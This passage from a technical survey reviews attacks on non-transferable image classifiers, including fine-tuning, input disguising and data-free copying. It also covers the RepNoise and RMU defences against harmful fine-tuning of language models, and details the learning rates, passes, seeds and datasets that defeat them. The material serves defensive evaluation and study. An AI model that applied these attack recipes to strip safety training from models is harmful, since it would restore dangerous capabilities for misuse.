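The results for the attacker with labelled restricted data are harder to interpret, because this attacker has the most useful data yet did worse than TransNTL against every defence except SOPHON. CUTI-domain looks almost immune to this attack, at 15.9%.

But the same CUTI-domain network reached 63.8% when the attacker had restricted images without labels. An attacker with labels can ignore them and run the unlabelled attack, so labels cannot make the attacker weaker. The 15.9% therefore measures how badly four particular fine-tuning runs went. Two of the runs retrained all the weights, and one of these broke the network, leaving accuracy at 10.1% on permitted data and 8.8% on restricted data. Ding and colleagues had found CUTI-domain similarly sensitive to the attacker's learning rate.

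Updating only the last layer left restricted accuracy at 24.5% or below for all the defences. SOPHON's was 24.8% before the attack, so the attack did not raise it. The large recoveries came from retraining the whole network, so a test that freezes most of the weights can make any of these methods look robust.

It is fairer to judge each barrier by the attack that recovered the most accuracy on the restricted domain. The highest accuracy was 52.8% for NTL, 60.6% for CUPI-domain, 63.7% for H-NTL, 63.8% for CUTI-domain and 72.9% for SOPHON. By this measure, NTL, the oldest method, would be the strongest, and SOPHON, which was designed to resist fine-tuning on restricted data, would be the weakest. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from one pair of datasets with no reported error ranges. The results do support the narrower conclusion that each barrier failed against at least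 one attack that needed few resources.

### Adapting without labels

Wang and colleagues predicted that source-free domain adaptation would be ineffective on an NTL network, and even suggested regarding NTL as an attack on adaptation methods. Hong and colleagues tested six adaptation methods, and the results depended heavily on which one the attacker chose.

Against NTL, the CoWA attack raised accuracy on the restricted domain only from 9.9% to 12.4%. On its own, that result would have confirmed the prediction. But PLUE raised it to 52.8%, while AdaContrast and DIFO left accuracy on both domains at around 9%. Against H-NTL, however, PLUE reached only 20.1%, while DIFO reached 42.1% and SHOT 41.9%. A defender who tested against only one attack could easily have picked one that fails.

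PLUE succeeded with unlabelled training images, so the link between an image and its class name had to come from the protected network. That network had classified restricted images almost at random, but its weights still held enough information about the classes for the attacker to extend its classification ability to those images. This is what we would expect if NTL and CUTI-domain mostly move or misdirect restricted representations and leave much of the underlying ability intact. The result does not show how much class information the original restricted representations contained, because the attack also changed the feature extractor.

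### An overall score that can mislead

Hong and colleagues combine the two accuracies into one measure of overall performance,

$$\mathrm{OA} = \frac{\mathrm{SA} + (100 - \mathrm{TA})}{2},$$

where SA is accuracy on the permitted domain and TA accuracy on the restricted domain, both in percent. A perfect defence that leaves a ten-class network guessing on restricted data would score 95. They use the score to choose settings for each defence and to compare defences before an attack, where it makes reasonable sense, since the owner wants SA to be high and TA to be low.

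After an attack the score can point the wrong way. The table applies the formula to several outcomes from the benchmark.

| Network | SA | TA | OA |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-NTL before any attack | 87.2 | 9.9 | 88.7 |
| Undefended network | 88.2 | 65.7 | 61.3 |
| CUTI-domain after TransNTL | 81.3 | 61.0 | 60.2 |
| CUTI-domain after PLUE | 76.1 | 63.8 | 56.2 |
| Ten-class network that always guesses | 10.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
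| CUTI-domain after AdaContrast | 9.3 | 10.0 | 49.7 |
| SOPHON after labelled fine-tuning | 68.0 | 72.9 | 47.6 |

Against CUTI-domain, PLUE gave the attacker a network that classifies almost two thirds of restricted images correctly, while AdaContrast gave them a useless one. Yet AdaContrast produced the lower OA, which would make it the more harmful attack if a low OA meant a serious one. The formula also penalises an attacker for losing permitted accuracy, which they may not care about because they can keep an untouched copy of the network for permitted images and use the altered copy only for restricted ones.

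Hong and colleagues partly avoid the problem. They use OA to mark the most serious attack that uses permitted data, and TransNTL is the most serious of these by either measure. In the other two groups, they use restricted accuracy. Restricted accuracy after the best available attack is the more useful number for judging robustness throughout.

OA also keeps rising as restricted accuracy drops below chance, although consistent errors can reveal the right answer. On TerraInc, one of the nine datasets, CUTI-domain reduced restricted accuracy to 0.8%. A network can also reach such a low accuracy by giving every restricted image the same class, if few of the images belong to that class.

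### What the benchmark leaves out

NTLBench does not include the accuracy of a new network trained on the attacker's labelled restricted images, which is the baseline for Ding and colleagues' SLC-AUC measure. If that accuracy were 70%, SOPHON's 72.9% would mean that the protected weights gave the attacker only about three extra points, which a defender could call a success. If it were 45%, the weights would have added about 28 points.

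A second useful baseline would be an undefended network fine-tuned on the attacker's data. The 65.7% figure comes from an undefended network without that fine-tuning, so it is not an upper limit, and SOPHON exceeded it. TransNTL trains a network to tolerate changes in appearance, which might also improve an undefended network's accuracy on the restricted domain. If so, the shares of 62% to 96% overstate how much of the defence's effect the attack removes.

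The benchmark also keeps the attacker's share of the data at 10% and does not test the repair that Hong, Shen and Liu proposed. These gaps make it hard to say how much harder a barrier makes the attack. They matter less for the claim that the barrier prevents transfer, because the results with only permitted data contradict it.

### Changing the inputs instead of the weights

*Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* shows that keeping the weights private and offering only queries doesn't restore the barrier. The attacker sees the network's score for each class and has 1% of the permitted data, along with unlabelled restricted images. The attack, JailNTL, alters each restricted image to resemble a permitted one while still showing the same object, then submits it as a normal query. All the experiments ran on one type of consumer graphics card.

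The table compares restricted accuracy (in %) after JailNTL and after TransNTL, whose attacker also has 1% of the permitted data but can change the weights.

| Permitted → restricted | Defence | No attack | TransNTL | JailNTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 → STL10 | NTL | 9.8 | 27.2 | 61.4 |
| CIFAR10 → STL10 | CUTI-domain | 9.0 | 60.3 | 64.7 |
| STL10 → CIFAR10 | NTL | 11.0 | 37.7 | 39.8 |
| STL10 → CIFAR10 | CUTI-domain | 9.9 | 55.9 | 43.5 |
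| VisDA | NTL | 6.7 | 11.1 | 21.7 |
| VisDA | CUTI-domain | 10.0 | 33.5 | 25.4 |

JailNTL did better than TransNTL in four of the six cases, despite having less access to the model. According to its abstract, JailNTL largely outperforms attacks that use the weights, but TransNTL was stronger in two of the three tests on CUTI-domain, by 12 and 8 points. Both attacks recovered less on VisDA, where the renderings and photographs differ more from each other than the two sets of small photographs do.

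JailNTL lowered accuracy on permitted images by 0.8 to 4.4 points, although it did not change the network. The loss arises because the experiments assume that the attacker cannot tell which test images are permitted and therefore alters all of them. An attacker who knows where the images come from could avoid this loss by leaving the permitted ones unaltered.

Hiding the scores would not help the owner much. In tests on CIFAR10 and STL10, a simpler version of the attack that learns how to alter images without using the network's outputs still reached 32.3% to 64.0%. Using the outputs added at most 7.5 points. Most of the attack's success therefore came from the two image collections, so someone who had never queried the network before could achieve most of it too.

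JailNTL corrects the image itself, much as an attacker in the one-dimensional example could subtract 10 from every restricted feature and then use the old head. No choice of weights can remove this weakness. If an altered image looks exactly like a permitted one and still shows the same object, a network that classifies permitted images correctly must classify it correctly too. Even an extractor that had lost all the class information in restricted images would be open to this attack, because the attack relies only on the network's ability to classify permitted images. The protection then depends on how hard it is to convert images from one domain to the other, which the owner cannot control.

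### Copying a protected network

An attacker could also copy the protected network through knowledge distillation, which trains a new "student" network to match the outputs of a "teacher". Data-free versions use synthetic images when the original data are unavailable. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied three such methods to NTL teachers. The attacker has the teacher's weights but no real images, and trains the student for up to 200 rounds on one consumer graphics card.

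In this setting the barrier carried over to the student networks. The experiments tested the three methods with two pairs of networks and two pairs of domains that share the same classes, in 12 cases. The students' accuracy on the restricted domain averaged between 9.9% and 11.8%, about the same as their teachers'. The students also lost much of their accuracy on the permitted domain. When that domain was CIFAR10, the teachers scored over 90% and the students between 9.9% and 52.5%. The losses were smaller in some cases when it was SVHN, where one student scored 89.2% compared with its teacher's 94.3%.

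Hong and colleagues attribute this to how data-free distillation chooses its images. A generator produces images on which the student and teacher disagree, because the student can learn the most from them. NTL makes a teacher respond very differently to the two domains, so a student that has learned only the permitted task disagrees with it most on images resembling restricted ones. The generator increasingly produces such images, and the student learns to copy the teacher's poor responses to them. Many of the methods also push synthetic images to match activation statistics stored in the teacher, which come from a mixture of both domains.

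An owner could use this effect to protect a network against copying, though Wang and colleagues did not design NTL for this purpose. Hong and colleagues tested this use separately and found that NTL sharply reduced how much of the permitted skill a data-free copy could acquire, in some cases to almost nothing.

The protection weakened once the person making the copy took the barrier into account. Small, deliberately chosen perturbations easily change NTL teachers' predictions on permitted images, but their predictions on restricted images are unusually hard to change this way, which agrees with the finding that restricted images fall deep inside the region of a single class. Hong and colleagues use this difference to filter the synthetic images. Their full method raised average restricted accuracy to between 12.9% and 51.6% in the same 12 cases. The student with the highest figure had 66.2%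 permitted accuracy, compared with 90.8% for its teacher.

They wanted students to learn the permitted task without inheriting the failure, and measured restricted accuracy to check whether the failure had carried over, not to recover the restricted task. The students with the best restricted accuracy remained well behind their teachers on permitted data, so copying sacrificed more permitted accuracy than TransNTL did. But copying required no real images.

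Distillation also tests the ownership mark in a way that the six watermark-removal methods did not. Using CIFAR10, Hong and colleagues trained NTL teachers to assign any image carrying a trigger pattern to a fixed class, much as an ownership patch causes errors. After ordinary data-free distillation, students assigned between 71.3% and 100% of triggered images to that class. Some of these students had collapsed to guessing, but others kept over 70% accuracy on clean images, so the mark can survive in a working copy. With the filtering method, the rate fell to between 2.2% and 68.5%, and the students' accuracy on clean images was between 46.9% and 77.8%. A mark that withstood 200 rounds of ordinary fine-tuning can therefore disappear when someone copies the network using a method designed to get around the barrier, although the copy will be less accurate than the original.

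## Turning harmful representations into noise in language models

The attacks on image barriers worked because most barriers misdirected an ability that the network still had. Rosati and colleagues saw the same weakness in the safety training of language models. Earlier studies had suggested that this training bypasses harmful capabilities but leaves them in place, so a little fine-tuning brings them back. The group's 2024 method, Representation Noising (RepNoise), tries to remove the information behind these capabilities. It adds a round of training before release that pushes the activations produced by harmful text towards random noise in every layer of the model.

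### Why the starting weights might govern relearning

To choose the released weights, the only part of an attack that the defender controls, Rosati and colleagues borrow a formula from Achille, Mbeng and Soatto, who asked how likely a network trained on one task is to reach a solution to another. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the loss on harmful text, $\theta_0$ the released weights, and $\theta_*$ weights that minimise this loss, reached at step $t_*$. In simplified form, the probability of getting from one to the other is

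$$p(\theta_*, t_* \mid \theta_0) \approx \underbrace{e^{-[\mathcal{L}(\theta_*) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_0)]}}_{\text{static potential}} \int_{\theta_0}^{\theta_*} \underbrace{e^{-\int_0^{t_*} \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\,dt}}_{\text{reachability}}\, d\theta(t).$$

The static potential depends only on the losses at the two ends. The integral adds up all the training paths between them, and a path counts for less the larger the gradients along it. (The symbol $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ stands here for the size of the gradient.)

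Their Theorem 1 states that the best starting weights for the defender are those that minimise $I(X;Z)$, the information that the activations $Z$ carry about a harmful input $X$. In the proof, raising the loss on harmful text is supposed to make training less likely to reach $\theta_*$. A higher loss is associated with lower $I(Z;Y)$, the information that the activations carry about the harmful output $Y$. Since $Z$ cannot contain more information about the output than about the input, reducing $I(X;Z)$ should also reduce $I(Z;Y)$.

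Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is an approximation. It leaves out the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and sets to zero a term for the divergence of the gradients, which measures whether nearby training paths spread apart or converge. They concede that this term might play a major role, but including it would require information about the curvature of the loss.

The proof has other gaps. The static potential equals $e^{\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_*)}$, so it grows when the initial harmful loss rises. If the loss at $\theta_*$ is 1, raising the starting loss from 2 to 5 makes this factor about 20 times larger and the attacker's success more likely, which is the opposite of the claim in the proof. The second step relies on Theorem 1 of the NTL paper, and so on that theorem's doubtful assumption about the head. It also uses the converse of the theorem,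 that lower information means higher loss, without proving it. In the third step, reducing $I(X;Z)$ lowers an upper bound on $I(Z;Y)$, but this forces $I(Z;Y)$ down only once the bound drops below its current value.

Even the role of the gradients is disputed. RepNoise is based on the argument that large harmful gradients are an obstacle to the attacker, but Nguyen and colleagues later derived bounds, for a simpler class of loss functions, in which small harmful gradients slow the attacker down. The theory is best read as motivation for the method, whose value has to be tested by experiment.

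### Three loss terms

RepNoise trains on pairs. Each pair contains one harmful question with two answers, a harmful one and a safe one, which is usually a refusal. With $K$ layers, activations $z_l$ in layer $l$, and Gaussian noise $\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\mathrm{keep}} + \beta\,\frac1K\sum_{l=1}^{K}\mathrm{MMD}(z_l, \epsilon) - \alpha \log\!\Big(\frac1K\sum_{l=1}^{K}\ell_l\Big).$$

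Here, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ follow the algorithm in the paper's appendix. The formula in the main text swaps them, which matters because the main model uses very different weights, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.001$.

The term $\ell_{\mathrm{keep}}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the safe answers and is meant to preserve the model's useful behaviour. The last term raises the loss on the harmful answers at every layer, using gradient ascent. The algorithm feeds each layer's activations directly into the model's output layer to predict the next word, and computes a loss $\ell_l$ from these predictions. The logarithm keeps this term from dominating. The gradient of the logarithm is the gradient of the average loss divided by that loss, so for the same underlying gradient, it is ten times smaller at a loss of 20 than at a loss of 2. Unlike the cap in NTL, the logarithm never stops the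 ascent completely.

The middle term moves the activations towards noise. These language models are transformers, in which each layer computes an attention output and the output of a small feed-forward network, and adds both to a running vector that it passes to the next layer. RepNoise acts on the feed-forward output before this addition, because afterwards the activations of neighbouring layers are very similar. Rosati and colleagues tried other places, including the attention output, and found this one the most effective. However, the attention outputs and the running vector can still carry information about the text past a layer whose feed-forward output is pure noise.

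A mask excludes the words that the harmful and safe texts share, in practice the question, so that only the representations of the harmful answer turn into noise and the model can still recognise what to refuse. Without the mask, the defence became erratic, with harmfulness after six attacks ranging from 0.00 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the layer-by-layer version of gradient ascent, harmfulness ranged from 0.38 to 0.69.

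### Noise as a target

According to the theory, the KL divergence between $P(Z \mid X)$, the distribution of activations for a given input, and the Gaussian should be small. If every harmful input produced the same Gaussian distribution, the activations would contain no information about the input. In practice the distribution is unknown, so Rosati and colleagues replace the divergence with the multi-kernel MMD from the NTL paper, which can be estimated from samples alone.

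NTL and RepNoise use the MMD in opposite directions. NTL increases the MMD between the two domains without setting a target for the restricted domain's representations. RepNoise adds the MMD between harmful activations and noise to its loss, which pulls those activations towards a fixed target. This term does not include harmless activations.

Replacing the KL divergence with MMD changes what the training requires. For example, suppose a batch contains four harmful answers, two about weapons (A) and two about fraud (B), and each activation is a single number. The table gives the MMD from a standard Gaussian, using the same fixed kernel as in the earlier example.

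| Activations of A, A, B, B | MMD from noise | Threshold that separates A from B |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10.2, 11, 11.2 | 1.12 | 10.6 |
| −1.2, −0.4, 0.4, 1.2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.29 | none |

The activations in the second row look almost exactly like a sample of noise, but each answer keeps its own position and a threshold at zero still separates the two subjects. In the third row all the information is gone, but the distance from noise is larger because the points are less spread out. Merging points raises the MMD in both methods. NTL maximizes the MMD, so it encourages merging on restricted data, while RepNoise minimizes it and so discourages merging.

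The second row would not be a solution under the KL divergence, which compares each input's activations with the noise separately, whereas MMD compares the whole batch with a batch of noise. A deterministic network maps each text to one fixed point, which can never match a Gaussian by itself. Making a batch look like noise is therefore a much weaker requirement than the one in the theory.

The first row points to a practical difficulty, which is that the gradient of the distance is almost zero when the activations lie far from the noise. NTL reaches this flat region after it has separated the domains, but RepNoise could reach it at the start of training, when pushing the activations toward the noise matters most. Kernel widths that adapt to the data reduce this problem.

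The paper's tests of the separate terms fit this picture. With gradient ascent but no noise term, harmfulness was 0.08 after a weak attack and 0.71 after the strongest, compared with 0.12 for the full method after the strongest attack. With the noise term but no ascent, it was 0.77 after the weak attack, well above the undefended model's 0.47. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noise alone may produce more compact representations, which are easier to learn from. Another possible reason, shown by the example, is that a model can imitate noise without erasing anything, but this does not explain why the defended model did worse than the undefended one.

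### The results of 2024

The main experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that already refuses harmful requests. Each attack fine-tuned it on either 1,000 or 10,000 pairs of questions and compliant answers, at one of three learning rates. The pairs came from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions in 14 categories of harm. A classifier trained on the same dataset then scored the harmfulness of the model's answers to 300 other questions. Before any attack, the undefended model and the RepNoise model both scored 0.05.

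| Defence | $3\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | $3\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 | $6\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | $6\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 | $8\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | $8\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More safety training | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
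| Security Vectors | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

RepNoise stayed between 0.08 and 0.13, while the undefended model reached 0.47 to 0.74. Gradient ascent only raises the loss on harmful answers, and adversarial loss combines this with the term that preserves harmless behaviour. Both slowed the weakest attack but had almost no effect against 10,000 samples. More training on refusals did not help. Security Vectors came closest to RepNoise, but it requires the defender to control the attacker's fine-tuning, so it cannot protect downloaded weights.

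In a second task, the attacker used 351 examples to train the model to continue toxic text. After the attacks, an independent scorer rated the undefended model's toxicity at 0.40 to 0.74 and the RepNoise model's at 0.00 to 0.07.

In both tests, according to the appendix, the defender trained on the same samples that the attacker later used, which favoured the defence. Other runs removed this advantage. When the defence and the attack each used a different 5,000 BeaverTails samples, harmfulness was still only 0.08 to 0.12. When the defence left out one of five kinds of harm, such as violence or privacy violations, and the attacker trained on that kind, harmfulness was 0.00 to 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 without a defence. RepNoise therefore generalises by the earlier definition, at least within one dataset.

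A low score can also mean that the model no longer writes sensible text. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the main model's answers were similar to the classifier's. After the strongest attack, the defended model scored 1.81 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.27 for the undefended model. But when Rosati and colleagues tried more learning rates, the defended model produced disfluent text at $4\times10^{-5}$ and $7\times10^{-5}$, both within the range of the main test.

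The method also kept harmfulness at or below 0.12 on Llama-2-13b-chat and on four smaller or similar-sized Qwen chat models, and many scores were exactly zero. Models with very low scores had often lost the ability to write coherently. When asked whether one may steal corn from the roadside, an attacked 4-billion-parameter Qwen model replied that "corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". An attacker gains little from such a model, so the defence has worked in that sense, but the result doesn't show whether a model can stay both fluent and safe.

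RepNoise depends on existing safety training. On the plain version of Llama-2-7b, which has none, it lowered harmfulness from 0.58 to 0.08 before an attack. Fine-tuning on 10,000 samples at the lowest learning rate then raised it to 0.63, not far below the 0.71 of the undefended version. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence from a wider set of experiments, in which a defence's effectiveness varied with the model's architecture and prior safety training.

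### Harmless use and harmless training

The defended model scored almost the same as the original on standard benchmarks. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 45%, compared with 46% for the original. Its largest loss on the general benchmarks was two points, on a set of school science questions.

The defended model also fully answered fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous, which these benchmarks did not show. XSTest contains such questions, including a request for the definition of a bomb. The original model complied fully with 88% of them and the defended one with 71%, while partial refusals rose from 4% to 17%. A user would notice that difference more than a point on MMLU. It also suggests that the noise somewhat affects harmless answers, just as defended image classifiers also fail outside their restricted domain.

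Harmless fine-tuning worked as well with RepNoise as without it on five tasks that turn sentences into structured records. One was the video-game task that the earlier defence from the same group had made impossible to learn. On that task, training raised the overlap with the correct output from 0.20 to 0.83 for the defended model and from 0.19 to 0.83 for the undefended model. The five tasks are narrow, but the result distinguishes RepNoise from defences that protect a model by making it untrainable.

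However, harmless training can weaken the protection. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the defended model on each of the five tasks and then ran their weakest attack. Harmfulness stayed at or below 0.08 for four of them but reached 0.27 after training on CACAPO, a collection of Dutch and English news.

The paper also says that RepNoise defends against two kinds of fine-tuning that contain no harmful answers, but its results only partly support this. After training on ten examples of an absolutely obedient assistant, the undefended model's harmfulness rose to 4.2 out of 5 and the defended model's to 3.4, which is lower but still unsafe. After training on Alpaca, a set of 52,002 ordinary instructions, the defended model was more harmful than the undefended one, at 2.13 compared with 1.68. In both tests, the defence settings differed from those used for the main model.

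### Does the protection depend on depth?

Rosati and colleagues attribute their results to RepNoise removing harmful information from all layers, while simpler defences change only the top ones. In their most direct test of this, they froze some layers of the 32-layer model while applying RepNoise, then attacked the model with all layers trainable.

| Layers frozen during the defence | $3\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | $3\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 | $6\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 |
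|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

Freezing layers 0 to 10 removed all protection, and after the weakest attack the model was more harmful than an undefended model. Freezing the upper third made no difference. This supports the earlier doubt about defences that alter only the top layers.

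The last row does not fit the pattern, because freezing only the last layer let one attack through at 0.67, while freezing layers 20 to 31, which appear to include the last layer, did not. Each figure seems to come from a single run, and the method's results vary greatly between runs, so the moderate differences in this table are less reliable than the complete failure with the lowest layers frozen.

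Other measurements support the same conclusion. Adversarial loss changed the weights mostly in the last layers, whereas RepNoise changed them more evenly across layers. Predictions read out from each layer showed that adversarial loss had made harmful words unlikely only near the output, while RepNoise had done so throughout the network. In a two-dimensional plot of the last layer's activations, the RepNoise model's harmful examples were squeezed into a small region but remained separate from the harmless ones along one axis.

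The linear probe results are harder to interpret. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear classifier on average activations from 15,000 examples to predict whether a text was harmful. In the main text, the probes were significantly less accurate on a RepNoise model than on the original model or one defended with adversarial loss. Fine-tuning the original model on harmful data did not make the probes more accurate, which suggests that the attack uses information already in the model.

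However, that RepNoise model was an earlier version with $\beta = 4$. The version that produced the main results used $\beta = 0.001$, and its average probe accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points lower than the original model's, a difference that was not statistically significant at the 5% level. In the search over settings, harmfulness under the strongest attack reached 0.65 with $\beta = 4$ but only 0.12 with $\beta = 0.001$. So the version that lost more of the information measured by the probes failed to resist the attack, while the other version resisted it. This fits poorly with the claim that RepNoise resists attacks because it removes information about harmfulness.

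The probes may measure the wrong thing, because recognising that a text is harmful takes less information than writing a useful harmful answer. A defence could damage the information needed to write such an answer while leaving intact the information needed to recognise harmful requests, which a model must do to refuse them. Testing this would require measuring how much specific harmful knowledge, such as the steps of a procedure, can be recovered from the activations.

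### Attacks that succeeded in the original paper

Rosati and colleagues report several ways to defeat their own method. Training on 10,000 samples at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ raised harmfulness to 0.74. Rates above $8\times10^{-4}$ ruined the model's text, so an attacker has a limited but usable range. Two passes over the 10,000 samples also succeeded at $8\times10^{-5}$, the highest rate in the main test. One pass took 26 minutes on four graphics cards that together rent for 1.40 Canadian dollars an hour, so two passes would fit within an hour's rental.

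Changing the harmful dataset had an even larger effect. HEx-PHI is another collection of harmful questions, similar to BeaverTails but with different sources, formatting and some new categories, such as malware. After fine-tuning on 100 HEx-PHI questions with harmful answers, a model defended on BeaverTails had a harmfulness score of 0.74, compared with 0.06 after the same attack with 100 BeaverTails samples. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI examples to the defence reduced the score after the HEx-PHI attack to 0.01.

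Protection also failed to carry over from harmful questions to toxic text. A model defended on BeaverTails scored 0.63 for toxicity after the weakest toxic-text attack, compared with 0.40 for a model with no defence. A model defended on toxic text had some protection against the weakest harmful-question attack (0.05 compared with 0.47), but little against the strongest (0.64 compared with 0.74). The generalisation to unseen categories within BeaverTails thus covers data from a source the defender has already sampled, but attackers may use a different one.

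The defence is also sensitive to its own training settings. The table shows harmfulness after the attack with 10,000 samples at $8\times10^{-5}$, with one defence setting changed at a time.

| Setting of the defence | Value used | Harmfulness | Changed value | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0.12 | $4\times10^{-5}$ | 0.74 |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.78 |
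| Noise weight $\beta$ | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.0001 | 0.75 |
| Random seed | 42 | 0.11 | 7 | 0.75 |

A third seed, 17, gave 0.77 in the same table, although the appendix elsewhere describes seed 17 as resisting even longer attacks. The main results all come from seed 42, and Rosati and colleagues say they did not average over seeds because the method is so sensitive to them. They suspect this happens because the representations that RepNoise turns into noise are so large, with thousands of numbers for every word in every layer. They suggest first reducing the representations to their most important directions.

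A developer could partly address the defence's sensitivity to its settings by using more compute to train several versions and releasing the most resistant one. But choosing a version by its resistance to known attacks risks selecting one that resists only those attacks.

The defence also takes more work to apply because it needs paired data. The researchers had the original chat model write a refusal for each harmful question, checked the refusals with their classifier and ended up with 18,106 pairs. When the defence used only 1,000 pairs, harmfulness after the attacks ranged from 0.28 to 0.73. With 2,500 pairs it stayed at or below 0.12 except after the strongest attack, where it reached 0.68.

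### Independent re-tests

In the original evaluation of RepNoise, every attack presented its training examples in a fixed order. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the attacks on the published RepNoise weights with the original code, data and settings, but shuffled the examples. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds.

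With shuffling switched off, the re-test reproduced the published figures. With shuffling on, those figures fell within the range of the five runs, but at $6\times10^{-5}$ and $8\times10^{-5}$ the most harmful run scored almost the same as the undefended model. The original paper had shown that the defence's success depends on the seed used to train it. The re-test shows that, even for a fixed, successfully defended model, it also depends on the seed of the attack, which the attacker chooses. At 26 minutes per run, an attacker can run the attack five times in a little over two hours and keep the most harmful model.

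Qi and colleagues then replaced the original training code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, keeping the model, data and hyperparameters the same. The two programs differed in details such as which words count towards the loss. With the standard trainer, the attacks succeeded more consistently and left the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. The original paper had claimed resistance under these conditions, so these attacks contradict its main result more directly than those with higher learning rates do.

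Nguyen and colleagues later trained their own version of RepNoise to compare with a new method. They reported that the BeaverTails subsets earlier work used for defence, attack and evaluation overlapped, so they built three separate sets. Their attacks used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They measured the share of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful.

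| Passes over the attack data | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (%) | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 55.8 |

| Learning rate of the attack | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $1\times10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ | $1\times10^{-4}$ | $5\times10^{-4}$ | $1\times10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (%) | 10.2 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 56.1 |

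Here RepNoise held for 20 passes before failing, and it failed abruptly when the learning rate doubled from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$. These results are more favourable than those of Qi and colleagues, because the defence withstood a range of attacks even with separate data. It fits the weak form of resistance, though the extra effort it demands is modest, since an attacker can freely change the learning rate.

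The two re-tests measure slightly different things. Nguyen and colleagues call their model Llama-2-7B without saying whether it was the chat version, which may matter because RepNoise had protected the plain version poorly. They also ran these attacks with a single random seed, the practice that had hidden the failures in the original evaluation, so 9.6% may not be the worst an attacker could achieve at a rate of $5\times10^{-5}$.

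## Grouping or redirecting harmful representations, and whether separability protects

RepNoise trains the activations of harmful text to resemble random noise. Related methods move them to a fixed vector, turn them at right angles to their original direction, or group them away from harmless activations. These methods were mostly designed to stop attackers who craft prompts or manipulate the model's inputs without changing its weights. Success against such attackers is weak evidence that a method resists fine-tuning.

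### Steering towards a fixed vector

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a language model and leave the rest intact. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Let $M_{\mathrm{old}}(x)$ and $M_{\mathrm{new}}(x)$ be the activations of one chosen layer before and after the change. RMU minimises

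$$\mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{hazardous}}\,\|M_{\mathrm{new}}(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{ordinary}}\,\|M_{\mathrm{new}}(x) - M_{\mathrm{old}}(x)\|^2,$$

where $u$ is a random vector that stays fixed throughout training and $c$ is a large constant. The first term moves all hazardous text towards the same point, and the second holds the activations of ordinary text in place.

The first version of RMU was called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT) and used a different target, $M_{\mathrm{old}}(x) + c\,h$. For the topic of penetration testing, $h$ is the activation for "You are a novice at penetration testing" minus the activation for the same sentence with "an expert" in place of "a novice". If training reached RMU's target exactly, all hazardous texts would have the same activation at that layer and be indistinguishable there. CUT's target shifts their activations by the same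 amount for a given $h$, which preserves the distances between them, as in the earlier example of shifted classes.

CUT nevertheless worked well on the benchmark. It lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the computer security ones, where chance is 25%. Its score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Linear probes trained on half of the questions to predict the right answer from each layer's activations did only slightly better than chance, and the paper concludes that CUT does more than hide the knowledge superficially.

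That conclusion may be too strong, because CUT updates only the chosen layer and the two below it. The weights above those layers are unchanged, so any knowledge stored there is still present, and an attacker might only have to repair three layers. A probe can show that the network no longer retrieves an answer, but not that the weights needed to produce it are gone.

The choice of training data also suggests that ordinary training on a neighbouring subject may restore some of the unlearned knowledge. The researchers had collected harmless biology and programming texts for the second term of the loss, but unlearning worked better with unrelated Wikipedia articles, which did not lead the model to relearn what it had lost. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites two studies of unlearning, by Łucki and others and by Deeb and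 Roger, among the evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safeguards.

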